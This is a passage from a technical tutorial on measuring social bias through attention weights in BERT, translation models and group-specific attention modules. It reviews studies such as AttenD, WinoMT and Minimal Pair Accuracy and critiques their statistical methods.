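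Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with a single head and a sentence calling women more emotional. The normalized weight from "emotional" to the group word was 0.0167 for "women" and 0.0073 when "men" replaced it. In a random head outside the selected set, the weight hardly changed. The normalization sets the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 1, leaving out special tokens and punctuation. In both sentences, the group word therefore received far less attention than the most attended word, and part of the drop could come from a change in the largest weight.

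A weakness of the design is that the original sentence is always written by a person, while its partner is always an edited copy. A forum post about women may contain other clues to its subject, so "men" may fit the rest of the post badly. A head could give less attention to any word that fits badly, whether or not a stereotype is involved. If most of the original sentences were about women, a head that generally gives more attention to the word "women" would have the same effect.

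Neutral target words would test both explanations. Suppose "emotional" gives 0.030 of its attention to "women" and 0.020 to "men", a difference of 0.010. If "tired" gives 0.028 and 0.019 in sentences from the same forum, its difference is 0.009, so only 0.001 is specific to "emotional". Testing heads outside the selected set does not replace this control, because those heads may respond less to group words in general.

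### Appending the groups to the sentence

Gaci and colleagues kept the sentence unchanged and put the group names in a second text, since BERT accepts two texts at once. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and a separator, they added "he" and "she". In the head they show, "doctor" attended much more to "he" than to "she", and in another head "nurse" attended to "she". With racial groups as the second text, "math" attended more to "asian" than to "white" or "black". Because all the groups appear in the same input, this design works for any number of groups and doesn't need a second version of the sentence, which might be awkwardly worded.

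To turn such patterns into a score, Gaci and colleagues collected the weights that all the tokens of the sentence give to one group word. This produces a list a_i for each group i. The score is the average Pearson correlation between these lists,

S = mean of ρ(a_i, a_j),

over all sentences and all pairs of groups. They call this a measure of bias, but it runs the other way: a score of 1 means that the lists have the same pattern, and lower scores mean more bias. On news commentary, with scores multiplied by 100, BERT had 84.52 for gender, 79.65 for race and 82.57 for religion, and 82.25 overall. The lower layers had the lowest correlations. Gaci and colleagues attributed this to their being closer to the input words.

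Correlation does not detect a preference that is the same for every word. Suppose three words of a sentence give weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 to "man", and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 to "woman". Every word gives "man" twice as much attention, yet the correlation is exactly 1, the score for a model without bias. Correlation can also indicate bias when the weights are nearly equal. If the weights are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.10 for one group and 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10 for the other, no weight differs by more than 0.01, but the correlation is −0.5.

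A plot in the appendix avoids this problem by using plain attention differences. For each word in a list, Gaci and colleagues averaged its attention weight to "man" over all sentences containing it and subtracted its average attention weight to "woman". In BERT, the differences for words with gender stereotypes, such as "doctor" and "nurse", were spread widely on both sides of zero.

The second text was always "man, woman", so "man" always stood next to the separator. A head that attends more to the position after the separator would therefore seem to favor men. This effect could shift all the points in the plot in roughly the same direction, but it would not easily explain the differences between words. For a single word, though, the sign of the difference means little unless one averages over both orders.

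Later researchers have compared the candidates side by side in much larger models. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, compare how a large language model distributes its attention over the entities named in an ambiguous question. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to demographic words only as a baseline for detecting biased answers, and cautions that such attention does not show how the model uses that information when choosing an answer.

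### Retraining BERT to equalize attention

Gaci and colleagues then used a method they call AttenD to retrain BERT so that every token of a sentence would give equal attention to all the groups in the second text. The training objective had two parts. One was the squared difference between the attention to the first group and the attention to each of the others. The other was the squared difference between the retrained model's attention within the sentence and that of an unchanged copy of BERT, which helped preserve what BERT had learned about language. In 80 percent of the training steps, the second text consisted of random words, and the model was trained to match the original attention to those words as well. Otherwise it might have learned to spread its attention evenly over any second text.

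The overall correlation score rose from 82.25 to 93.78. Gaci and colleagues also tested whether the model's behavior changed. They used two collections of sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, to measure how often the model gave a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than a contrasting one. A score of 50 means no preference. They also used an inference test, in which the model decides whether "The driver owns a van" implies or contradicts "The man owns a van". The first sentence does neither, so the model should give the answer "neutral" a probability of 100 percent.

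The table compares AttenD with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), an older method that balances the groups in the training text and does not deal with attention directly.

| Test | BERT | CDA | AttenD | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attention | 82.25 | 78.61 | 93.78 | 100 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 60.48 | 55.06 | 54.58 | 50 |
| StereoSet | 56.04 | 54.18 | 53.18 | 50 |
| Inference, gender | 36.38 | 64.00 | 65.91 | 100 |
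| Inference, race | 75.96 | 77.33 | 92.26 | 100 |
| Inference, religion | 43.47 | 49.00 | 68.51 | 100 |

AttenD improved every score and did little damage to BERT's general abilities, lowering its language modeling score from 83.70 to 82.27. But some of the results for gender are doubtful. On the gender inference test, the same version of AttenD scores 65.91 in the main results but 1.31 in the appendix, which compares variants of the method. Its scores for race and religion are about the same in both. On CrowS-Pairs, its gender score is 51.53 in the main results but 57.36 in the appendix, hardly better than BERT's 58.02. The paper does not explain either discrepancy. CrowS-Pairs is also a weak measure, and *GRADIEND* cites criticism of its spurious correlations and its flawed assumptions about social categories.

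Some researchers doubt that attention explains what a model does. Gaci and colleagues replied that these critics had mostly studied recurrent networks, in which attention plays a smaller part than in transformers, and that whether attention explains anything depends on what one means by an explanation. They also cited their own finding that reducing bias in attention reduced it in BERT's vectors and predictions, which suggests that attention contributes to the model's decisions.

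The retraining changed the whole encoder, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about attention than if it had changed only attention. The easiest way to make a token give equal attention to "he" and "she" in every head may be to make their vectors more alike. Their values would then become more alike too, as would everything later layers compute from them. The predictions could therefore improve even if the attention weights played no part. Retraining only the query and key matrices would come closer to isolating attention.

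The results for CDA support the same conclusion. CDA made BERT's attention more biased by the correlation score, yet it improved BERT's results on CrowS-Pairs and the gender inference test almost as much as AttenD did. Gaci and colleagues suspected that such methods leave bias hidden in the attention, and that it might reappear in predictions. That remains possible, but in these tests a model's attention score did not predict its behavior well.

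The order of the groups also affected the retraining. With a random order, the score on the inference test for race was 54.71, compared with 93.31 for a fixed order in the same set of results and 75.96 for untreated BERT. Gaci and colleagues suggested that changing the order confused the model, and left the question to future work. A method meant to treat groups equally should not depend so much on which group comes first.

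### Frequency and word pieces

Two sentences that differ only in the group word can still differ in more than the group, because one group word may be far more common in the training text than the other. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that predominantly female and non-white first names were rarer than others in the training text of four models, including BERT. BERT's vectors for rare names also changed less from one context to another. A name's frequency had a rank correlation of 0.492 with BERT's racial bias, and the rarer names of minority groups were more strongly associated with unpleasantness. A difference in attention between a common white name and a rare Black name could therefore reflect race, rarity or both.

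Rare names are also more likely to split into several tokens, and An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated the effect of this splitting from that of the group. They sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference. Each name's profile recorded how often BERT chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". They then tried to assign names from two sets to the right set using only these profiles. If BERT treated the sets alike, about half of the assignments would be right.

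Nearly all comparisons were close to 100 percent, both for names that differed in race but had the same gender and number of tokens, and for names of the same race and gender that differed only in the number of tokens. An exception was that BERT did not distinguish one-token Asian men's names from one-token Asian women's names. So splitting a name into more tokens affects a model's behavior on its own, but it does not account for all of the difference between groups. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) supports this with a different method. In its experiments, models gave significantly more probability to a string when it was a single token than when it was split, and the effect grew during training.

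These studies measured vectors and outputs rather than attention, but attention is probably affected too, since a head computes its weights from the same vectors. Group words should therefore match in frequency and number of tokens. An and Rudinger point out that "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in RoBERTa and GPT-2, so token counts have to be matched again for each tokenizer. Matching the number of tokens also keeps every later word at the same position in both sentences.

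Close matches in frequency are often unavailable, especially for names. A researcher can then measure how much frequency matters by comparing a common and a rare name from the same group. If "nurse" gives 0.02 more attention to a common white woman's name than to a rare one, a difference of 0.02 between the common name and a rare Black woman's name is no evidence about race.

### Why a thousand sentences may count as ten

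Many studies insert group words and target words into a few fixed sentence templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the results depend on the wording. They applied the method of Kurita and colleagues, which compares probabilities for a hidden word, to RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. With the template "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 21.74 percent of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 66.52 percent, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6.09 percent. A study using only one of these templates could have reported a strong association in either direction, depending on which one it used. In a separate test of sentiment, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias from the original.

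More recent models also react to wording, though not always in the same way. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked two commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to rate places on qualities such as their inhabitants' intelligence. Four rewordings did not reveal stronger bias than the original template. But when the rating scale was reversed, GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence from a place's coordinates rose from 10 to 61 percent.

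If results vary between templates, the template is the unit of analysis. For example, a study might put 200 pairs of names into each of 10 templates and find a mean attention difference of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between templates and another 0.02 within each template. Treating all 2,000 sentence pairs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.0006, which puts the result more than six standard errors from zero. But the 200 pairs in a template share the same wording, so adding more names does not show how the result would change with other wordings. Averaging within each template and analyzing the 10 averages gives a standard error of about 0.006, which puts the result less than one standard error from zero.

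The same reasoning applies to models. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which measured stereotypes in several languages, compared families of models using a sample size of ten, the number of models, regardless of how many test items each had answered. It found no difference between the families (p = 0.79). Counted this way, a study that tests only BERT and finds an attention difference has a sample of one, however many sentences it uses.

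Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, treats the template as the unit of analysis. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT with further training on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, inserted descriptions of eight groups, such as "black female", and compared the probabilities the model gave to a hidden word. Both of the audit's methods use these output probabilities rather than attention, but its statistics would suit an attention study equally well. For each word, Soetan used paired t-tests to compare each group with white men in the same sentences. "Requested", for example, was less probable for Black men than for white men (t = 5.906, p = 0.0001).

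Some of these samples are small because each word fits only some of the 98 sentence templates. For "confused", the audit reports t = 3.207 and p = 0.033 for Hispanic men, values that correspond to a test on five templates.

### Testing many heads at once

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for testing many heads, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. BERT-base has 144 heads, so a difference in any one head would need p < 0.00035 instead of p < 0.05 to count as significant. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can miss real differences.

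The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the share of false findings among those a study reports. One sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ (k/m) × 0.05.

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. If the five smallest p-values of 144 heads were 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0009, 0.003 and 0.02, the thresholds would be 0.0003, 0.0007, 0.0010, 0.0014 and 0.0017. The first three heads would count as significant, provided that no larger p-value met its own threshold.

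The procedure works only if m includes the tests that failed, because a list of only significant results always passes in full. In the ClinicalBERT audit, Soetan lists 17 significant results and reports that all of them survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Two of them have p = 0.050. The largest of the 17 p-values has to meet a threshold of 0.05 × 17/m, so these two can pass only if m was 17, which would mean that the correction covered only the results that were already significant.

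The audit's word lists have 17 entries, and it compares seven groups with white men, so it may have run as many as 119 tests. With m = 119, only three results would remain significant: the lower probabilities of "requested" for Black men and Black women, and of "agreed" for Black women. The audit's summary also counts 32 significant findings instead of 17. Its main claim, that 65.6 percent of the findings contradict the patterns in the hospital notes, is based on those 32. That percentage is not reliable, because the data behind it include words such as "cooperative", for which the audit lists no significant difference.

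Attention heads are not independent, and one change in the input can affect dozens of them. A permutation test accounts for this. If the group made no difference, swapping the labels of the two sentences in a pair would not matter, so one can randomly flip the sign of each template's attention differences, in all heads together, and record the largest t-value among the 144 heads. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the maximum tends to be by chance. A head stands out if its actual t-value exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. A study with very few templates cannot produce a very small p-value this way, because there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to flip the signs with 10 templates and 32 with five.

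## Attention to gendered pronouns in translation models

If "emotional" attends more to "women" than to "men" in BERT, no output shows how the model used the word. Translation can provide such an output. English uses "librarian" for either gender, but Italian uses *la bibliotecaria* for a woman and *il bibliotecario* for a man. A system that translates "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" has to choose between them, and only "she" indicates which is correct. Italian usually drops the pronoun in such a sentence, so only the article and the noun show the librarian's gender in the translation.

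### Sentences with a right answer

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences. Each sentence names two people by their jobs or roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. The pronoun is neutral in 240 sentences, and the rest are split almost equally between male and female pronouns. The set also balances stereotypical cases, such as a female nurse, with cases that go against the stereotype, using US labor statistics to classify them.

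To score each translation automatically, one program finds the Italian word that corresponds to the English job, and another determines its grammatical gender. In 2019, four commercial systems got the gender right in only 39 to 42 percent of the Italian translations. Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before the women's jobs and "handsome" before the men's, which raised Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1 to 63.5 percent. The pronoun already indicated the gender in these sentences, so the system had not been making full use of it.

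Some Italian nouns, such as *l'assistente* ("the assistant"), have the same form for men and women, and the scoring counts these as errors. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, had a linguist label 500 translations from each of two models, and 11 to 12 percent showed no gender. The automatic labels matched the linguist's for 92 percent of one model's translations and 88 percent of the other's. A system that always used the pronoun could therefore score well below 100 percent, though this doesn't explain scores as low as those of 2019.

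### Counting pairs instead of sentences

A system can translate gender correctly by relying on a stereotype instead of the pronoun. For example, one that always translates "librarian" as *la bibliotecaria* gets every female librarian right. Manna and colleagues therefore compared 1,584 WinoMT sentences with versions that differ only in the pronoun's gender. Their metric, Minimal Pair Accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the system uses the feminine form with "she" and the masculine form with "he".

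They tested three encoder-decoder models. OPUS-MT translates only from English to Italian, and its encoder has 6 layers of 8 heads. NLLB-200 and mBART handle many languages, and their encoders have 12 layers of 16 heads. The first two columns of the table give accuracy on the main WinoMT set, and the last column gives the share of correct pairs in which the job is stereotypically held by women.

| Model | Women correct | Men correct | Correct pairs | Of these, women's jobs |
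|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 20.6% | 70.1% | 6.12% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200 | 41.8% | 79.6% | 30.24% | 69.1% |
| mBART | 46.5% | 83.2% | 38.45% | 61.9% |

All three models handled men better than women, and all three had far fewer correct pairs than correct sentences. Most of the correct pairs involved jobs such as librarian, which the models could switch to the masculine when the pronoun was "he". Switching to the feminine was harder, and no model produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

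The pairs also show how little OPUS-MT used the pronoun. For stereotypically female jobs, it was right in 34.1 percent of the sentences with "she" and 59.1 percent of those with "he". If results on the two sentences in a pair were independent, it would get both right in about 20 percent of the pairs. It did so in about 10 percent, as one would expect if it usually gave each job a fixed gender, so that being right about "she" meant being wrong about "he". For mBART, the same calculation gives 44 percent, and the actual figure is about 48 percent.

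Even when OPUS-MT correctly used a feminine form against the stereotype, it was mostly not responding to the pronoun. It used the feminine for about 73 of the 792 women in stereotypically male jobs, but the scoring found a masculine form in the matching "he" sentence for only about 17 of them. One likely reason for the other 56 or so is that some Italian job nouns, such as *guardia* (guard), are always grammatically feminine.

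### Which encoder heads attended to the pronoun

In these sentences the pronoun comes after the job, but an encoder can still mix "she" into the vector for "librarian", which the decoder uses when it writes the Italian noun. Manna and colleagues therefore measured the attention weight from the job to the pronoun in every encoder head. They averaged it over the correct pairs only, reasoning that the model must have used the pronoun in those pairs. They also measured how much the decoder attended directly to the English pronoun when it wrote the noun, but found no notable pattern.

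In OPUS-MT, a single head in the second layer was clearly above the uniform baseline of 1/13. In NLLB-200 and mBART, at least two heads were, and they were in deeper layers. These two models also had more correct pairs, so Manna and colleagues suggested that using several heads and layers helps a model translate gender correctly.

Three models are too few to support this. OPUS-MT is also the smallest, with 48 encoder heads, while the others have 192 each. One prominent head in OPUS-MT is therefore a larger share of the total than two would be in mBART. The models also differ in their training data and methods, either of which could explain the difference in accuracy.

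Manna and colleagues then separated feminine from masculine pronouns. In OPUS-MT and mBART, feminine pronouns received strong attention in a few heads, while masculine pronouns received weaker attention spread over more heads. NLLB-200, whose heads lean in opposite directions, did not fit this pattern. The researchers linked the pattern in OPUS-MT and mBART to earlier findings that language models treat the masculine as the default and process feminine gender more locally.

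### Gender and stereotype varied together

Manna and colleagues warned that the difference might not come from gender. Because most of the correct pairs involved stereotypically female jobs, most of the feminine pronouns matched the stereotype and most of the masculine ones contradicted it. A head that attends more to any pronoun matching the job's stereotype would therefore appear to attend more to feminine pronouns.

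The size of this effect depends on the mix of jobs. Let g be the extra attention a pronoun gets for being feminine, and s the extra attention it gets for matching the stereotype. If the two simply add up, "she" gets g + s more attention than "he" with a stereotypically female job, and g − s more with a stereotypically male one. If a share q of the pairs have stereotypically female jobs, the average attention difference is

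q(g + s) + (1 − q)(g − s) = g + (2q − 1)s.

For OPUS-MT, q is 0.823, so the difference is g + 0.65s. If gender had no effect but a matching pronoun got 0.10 more attention, feminine pronouns would still average 0.065 more attention than masculine ones. For mBART, the same assumptions give a difference of 0.024.

Calculating the difference separately for the two kinds of jobs and then averaging the two results removes the effect of the stereotype. However, OPUS-MT has only about 17 correct pairs with stereotypically male jobs, too few for a reliable average in each of 48 heads. Including the incorrect pairs would provide enough sentences but would also add many in which the model ignored the pronoun.

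*A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) suggests that in other models, gender does matter apart from the stereotype. The researchers had two large encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5 and mT0, translate WinoMT into Spanish and German. Instead of attention weights, they used Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each English word contributed to the choice of the translated job noun. They grouped the results by model, language and whether the pronoun matched the stereotype, which gives eight comparisons between women and men. The pronoun contributed more for women in six of them, including three of the four in which both genders went against the stereotype. The women and men had different jobs, so these comparisons are less closely matched than comparisons between paired sentences.

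Yet accuracy was lower for women in all eight comparisons. When mT0 translated stereotypical cases into Spanish, the pronoun's average contribution was 0.203 for women and 0.189 for men, but the model translated only 36.6 percent of the women correctly, compared with 94.3 percent of the men. A masculine default would explain both results, because the model would write the masculine form even without using "he", while "she" would have to outweigh the default and often fails to. Attanasio and colleagues also found that the pronoun contributed more to correct translations than to incorrect ones. So a larger contribution can be associated with better translation when individual sentences are compared, even though translations are less accurate overall for the group whose pronouns contribute more.

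### More attention, same translations

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three decoder-only models. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation-related requests and good responses. All three have 7 billion parameters and 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

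The prompt contains the whole English sentence before the model writes the Italian, so a decoder can always attend to "she". The researchers measured how much attention the model gave to the English pronoun while it wrote the Italian job noun and its article. They again used only correct pairs, and reported the results for feminine pronouns because masculine ones generally received weaker attention.

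They also added a measure called Prior Bias to show which gender the model uses by default. They replaced the gendered pronouns in WinoMT with "they", so the English gave no gender, and recorded how often the Italian noun was masculine, leaving out translations with no detectable gender.

| Measure | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the feminine pronoun, layer 15, head 10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
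| Attention to the feminine pronoun, layer 15, head 25 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Correct pairs | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Women correct | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Men correct | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Masculine forms with "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

From Llama 2 to TowerBase, attention to the feminine pronoun rose by more than half in head 10 and by a third in head 25, but the number of correct pairs fell by about 13 out of 1,584, a difference that could easily be chance. From TowerBase to TowerInstruct, the share of correct pairs tripled, although attention rose only slightly in head 10 and not at all in head 25. Someone who had only the attention weights would have wrongly placed the main improvement between Llama 2 and TowerBase.

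Instruction tuning made the model better at telling "she" from "he", as well as shifting it toward feminine forms. TowerInstruct got fewer men right than TowerBase, as a shift alone would cause, but it also got both sentences right in about 390 more pairs. Most of the increase came from stereotypically male jobs, so TowerInstruct's correct pairs were almost evenly divided between stereotypically male and female jobs, unlike those of the other models. Even so, three quarters of its translations with "they" were masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which introduced tests for translation to and from Basque, found a systematic preference for masculine forms in newer systems too, both general-purpose language models and dedicated translation systems.

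Manna and colleagues interpreted the results as two stages of learning, in which the additional training on translation data taught the model to find the pronoun and instruction tuning then taught it to use the pronoun. This interpretation fits the figures, but the study didn't test it directly.

### Checks and alternative explanations

The two heads distinguished between the people in a sentence, rather than attending to the pronoun whatever word the models were writing. Each WinoMT sentence also mentions a person the pronoun does not refer to, such as the analyst in the example about the librarian. When the models wrote the Italian word for this person, attention to the feminine pronoun was at most 0.04 in the two heads, compared with 0.11 to 0.19 for the person it did refer to. This difference makes it more striking that the increase in attention did not improve the translations.

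The attention figures leave out most of the sentences, though. Manna and colleagues used 195 correct pairs per model because TowerBase had only that many. TowerBase's attention of 0.17 therefore describes the eighth of the pairs that it translated correctly. Attention to "she" may have been low in the other seven eighths, which could explain the failures. Averaging the same heads over the incorrect pairs would show whether it was. If attention was just as high there, the model attended to the pronoun and still wrote the wrong form.

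The researchers used the same number of sentence pairs for each model, but not necessarily the same pairs. Stereotypically female jobs made up 77.4 percent of TowerBase's correct pairs and 50.4 percent of TowerInstruct's, so part of the small increase from 0.17 to 0.19 could reflect a different mix of jobs. This matters less for the larger increase between Llama 2 and TowerBase, since the share for Llama 2 was 73.4 percent. Measuring all three models on the pairs they all translated correctly would avoid the problem.

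Averaging over the article and the noun could also hide part of the change. In *la bibliotecaria*, the article comes first and commits the model to the feminine, so the pronoun matters most when the model writes *la*. Suppose the model gives the pronoun 0.40 of its attention at that point and 0.05 when it writes each of the noun's three pieces. The average is 0.14, and it would be 0.17 if the noun had only two pieces. Using only the weight from when the model writes the article would measure attention closer to the point where it chooses the gender.

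The pronoun may also have gained influence without changing the chosen word. Suppose a model's default gives *il* a score 2 points higher than *la*, and "she" adds 10 points to *la* for every unit of attention. At an attention weight of 0.11, the pronoun adds 1.1 points and *la* has a probability of 29 percent against *il*. At 0.17, it adds 1.7 points and the probability rises to 43 percent, but *il* is still more likely. This change would appear in the probabilities but not in a count of correct translations. Across 1,584 pairs, however, the extra influence would probably change the chosen word in at least some, and TowerBase had no more correct pairs than Llama 2.

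Prior Bias is weaker evidence on this point than the count of pairs because the sentences used to measure it contain no feminine pronoun. A model could make much better use of "she" and still write the masculine form 85 percent of the time when the pronoun is "they". The unchanged default shows only that the additional training did not make the model more likely to use feminine forms in general.

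An increase in attention to a group word therefore does not show that a model uses the word more. Manna and colleagues describe their attention results as correlational. The earlier study of encoders proposed activation patching, which copies a head's output from one sentence into another to see whether the translation changes. *Translation Heads* (2026) used patching to find heads that help a model choose the output language and preserve a sentence's meaning, but the studies of gendered pronouns did not use it. In a related experiment, *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) found several encoder heads in a version of NLLB-200 that linked English pronouns to the nouns they stand for, but forcing that attention up or down did not change how often the model preferred the right French pronoun.

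## Comparing groups that are built into the model

The comparisons so far all introduced the group through a word in the text, such as "women" or "she". A researcher can instead keep the text the same and change the model. The smallest change is to add a group label, an extra token that specifies the group. A larger one is to give each group its own attention module, and the largest is to train separately on each group's texts. *EmpathBERT* (2021), for example, continued BERT's training on blog posts by men and, separately, on posts by women. Because the text stays the same, a group word's frequency or number of tokens can't distort the comparison.

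The groups also usually consist of people who write or judge texts, rather than people the texts describe. If a module for Americans gives words about money more attention than a module for other people does, that is evidence of what Americans write about, not of a stereotype about them.

### An attention module for each group

Stewart and Mihalcea (2021), in *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?*, wanted to help people who seek advice online by predicting what readers would ask them. They collected 270,694 posts from five Reddit forums, on topics such as law and personal finance, with about 730,000 questions from readers. They divided the readers by expertise, usual reply speed and location. Experts were the quarter of readers who had made the largest share of their earlier comments in the same forum or related ones, and the rest were novices. They classed readers as fast or slow to reply,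 and as in the US or elsewhere based on places the readers had mentioned and local forums they had used.

The researchers started from BART, an encoder-decoder model. In one encoder layer, they replaced the usual attention module with a separate module for each group, and trained a shared module alongside them. For a reader from group g, the layer computes

f([Multihead_g(x); Multihead_shared(x)]),

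where each Multihead term is the output of all the heads in one module, the square brackets join the two outputs end to end, and f is a learned linear layer that combines them. Stewart and Mihalcea tried three positions for this layer and chose the earliest.

The modules did not improve the questions overall. The table compares them with a model that was given only the post and with a simpler model that was given the post and a group label.

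| Measure | Post only | Group label | Group modules | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the real question | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.157 | higher |
| Perplexity | 264 | 271 | 488 | lower |
| Share of distinct questions | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.511 | higher |
| Share already in the training data | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.468 | lower |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words of the real question. The model with group modules had much higher perplexity, and almost half of the questions it wrote already appeared in the training data. It did no better on posts that had drawn very different questions from two groups, where groups should matter most. Its word overlap on those posts was 0.155, compared with 0.160 for the model that saw only the post and 0.164 for the one with a label. It did beat the post-only model on a few types of question, such as those built on "where" and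 "who".

### What a group label can change

Stewart and Mihalcea compared attention using the model with a group label after the text, rather than comparing it between the modules. They ran the same post with each of two labels, took the weights from the first encoder layer, averaged the attention to each word over all heads and token pairs, and divided one group's average by the other's.

Stewart and Mihalcea show the ratios graphically for one example post per pair of groups, and report no average over posts and no statistical test. With the US label, the model gave relatively more attention to "booked tickets", and with the non-US label to "happened" and "few days ago". With the novice label, it gave relatively more to "friend" and "daughter", and with the expert label to "my". They found that these words seemed to match differences in the groups' real questions. But the match is loose,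 since they linked attention to "my" with experts in one post and with fast readers in another, and some words in a long post will fit almost any account.

This comparison is also limited in the first layer, where changing the label, like swapping a pronoun, changes only one score in an ordinary word's row. If the attention from "friend" to the label is 0.10 with one label and 0.20 with another, the weights from "friend" to all other tokens shrink by the same factor, 0.80/0.90 or about 0.89. A different label therefore can't make "friend" attend more to "daughter" and less to "tickets" there.

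Only the label's own row can change freely, so averaging over many rows can hide a large change in it. Suppose that in a post of 300 tokens, the label gives "daughter" 0.05 of its attention for novices and 0.01 for experts, while the other 299 rows give it 1/300 on average in both cases. The averages over all rows are 0.00349 for novices and 0.00336 for experts, a ratio of only 1.04. The label's row alone would show the fivefold difference. Later layers, where every vector may have changed, could also show a larger difference than the averages here.

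### The general procedure

Separate modules don't have this limit, since each has its own query and key matrices and can redirect the attention of any word. To compare them, a researcher runs the same text once with each group setting and collects the weights. If A_h^g(i, j) is the attention weight A_h(i, j) under group setting g, the average attention that token j receives from the module's H heads in a text of n tokens is

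c_g(j) = (1/(H·n)) Σ_h Σ_i A_h^g(i, j),

and the attention difference between groups a and b is c_a(j) − c_b(j). The researcher then averages this difference over many texts, for a set of words chosen in advance, such as words about money. Fixing the words beforehand prevents the kind of loose matching that a single post allows.

Only the layers after the shared module belong in the average. The shared module and every layer before it receive the same input and use the same matrices for all groups, so their attention differences are exactly zero, and including them would only pull the average toward zero. Later layers also share their matrices across groups, but they receive different vectors, so their attention can differ.

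Heads with the same number in separately trained modules may behave differently. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared decoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training in each model, but often in different places in the network. A difference between head 3 in one group's module and head 3 in another's could therefore come from a different arrangement of the same heads rather than a difference between the groups. Averaging over heads avoids this problem, though opposite differences may then cancel.

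A further complication is that the linear layer f in Stewart and Mihalcea's design can learn to give the group module little influence and rely on the shared one. The group modules' attention weights would still differ, but the differences would hardly affect the questions.

### Thirteen articles out of twenty

The same procedure works for two separately trained models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed POLITICS, an encoder for detecting political leanings in text, by further training RoBERTa on news articles from 11 US outlets. One training objective gave articles about the same story similar vectors if their outlets had the same leaning, and different vectors if the leanings were opposed. The researchers also hid names and emotional words more often than other words, so the model was trained more on predicting them. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa on the same articles while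 hiding words at random.

So the two models differ in how they learned, and neither represents a political group. But the same design would also work for comparing a model trained on left-leaning outlets with one trained on right-leaning outlets.

Liu and colleagues randomly picked 20 articles from a test of partisan news and displayed the last-layer attention from the classification marker to every other token, combined over all heads. These weights are a sensible choice because the classifier uses the marker's final vector. In 13 of the articles, they judged that POLITICS captured important names, events and emotional words that the other model did not. In one article, these included "Ashley Judd", "worst" and "Trump".

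This count is weak evidence, partly because it leaves out whether the ordinary model did better or tied in the other seven articles. If the ordinary model did better in all seven, the result would be unremarkable, since 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 13 heads about 13 percent of the time. If all seven were ties, POLITICS would have won 13 to 0, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries.

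The comparison also depends on a judgment about which words are important and how much attention counts as capturing them. Liu and colleagues give no threshold and don't mention using raters who didn't know which model they were judging. Even if the judgments are right, POLITICS had extra training on names and emotional words, so it might attend to them more without having learned anything about ideology. A better test would mark the political words in advance, measure the share of the marker's attention they receive in every test article, and retrain both models several times.

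*COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) compared outputs instead of attention. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.36 percent, while the Republican model gave it 2.13 percent and "liar" 2.96 percent. This kind of comparison doesn't require attention heads in the two models to correspond, and researchers can check it against what the groups think, as Jiang and colleagues did with survey data. But it doesn't show where in the model the difference lies.

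### Real groups and random groups

Any two modules trained on different people's texts will have somewhat different weights, even if the people were divided at random. Researchers therefore need to compare the attention difference between an expert module and a novice module with the differences between modules trained on random groups.

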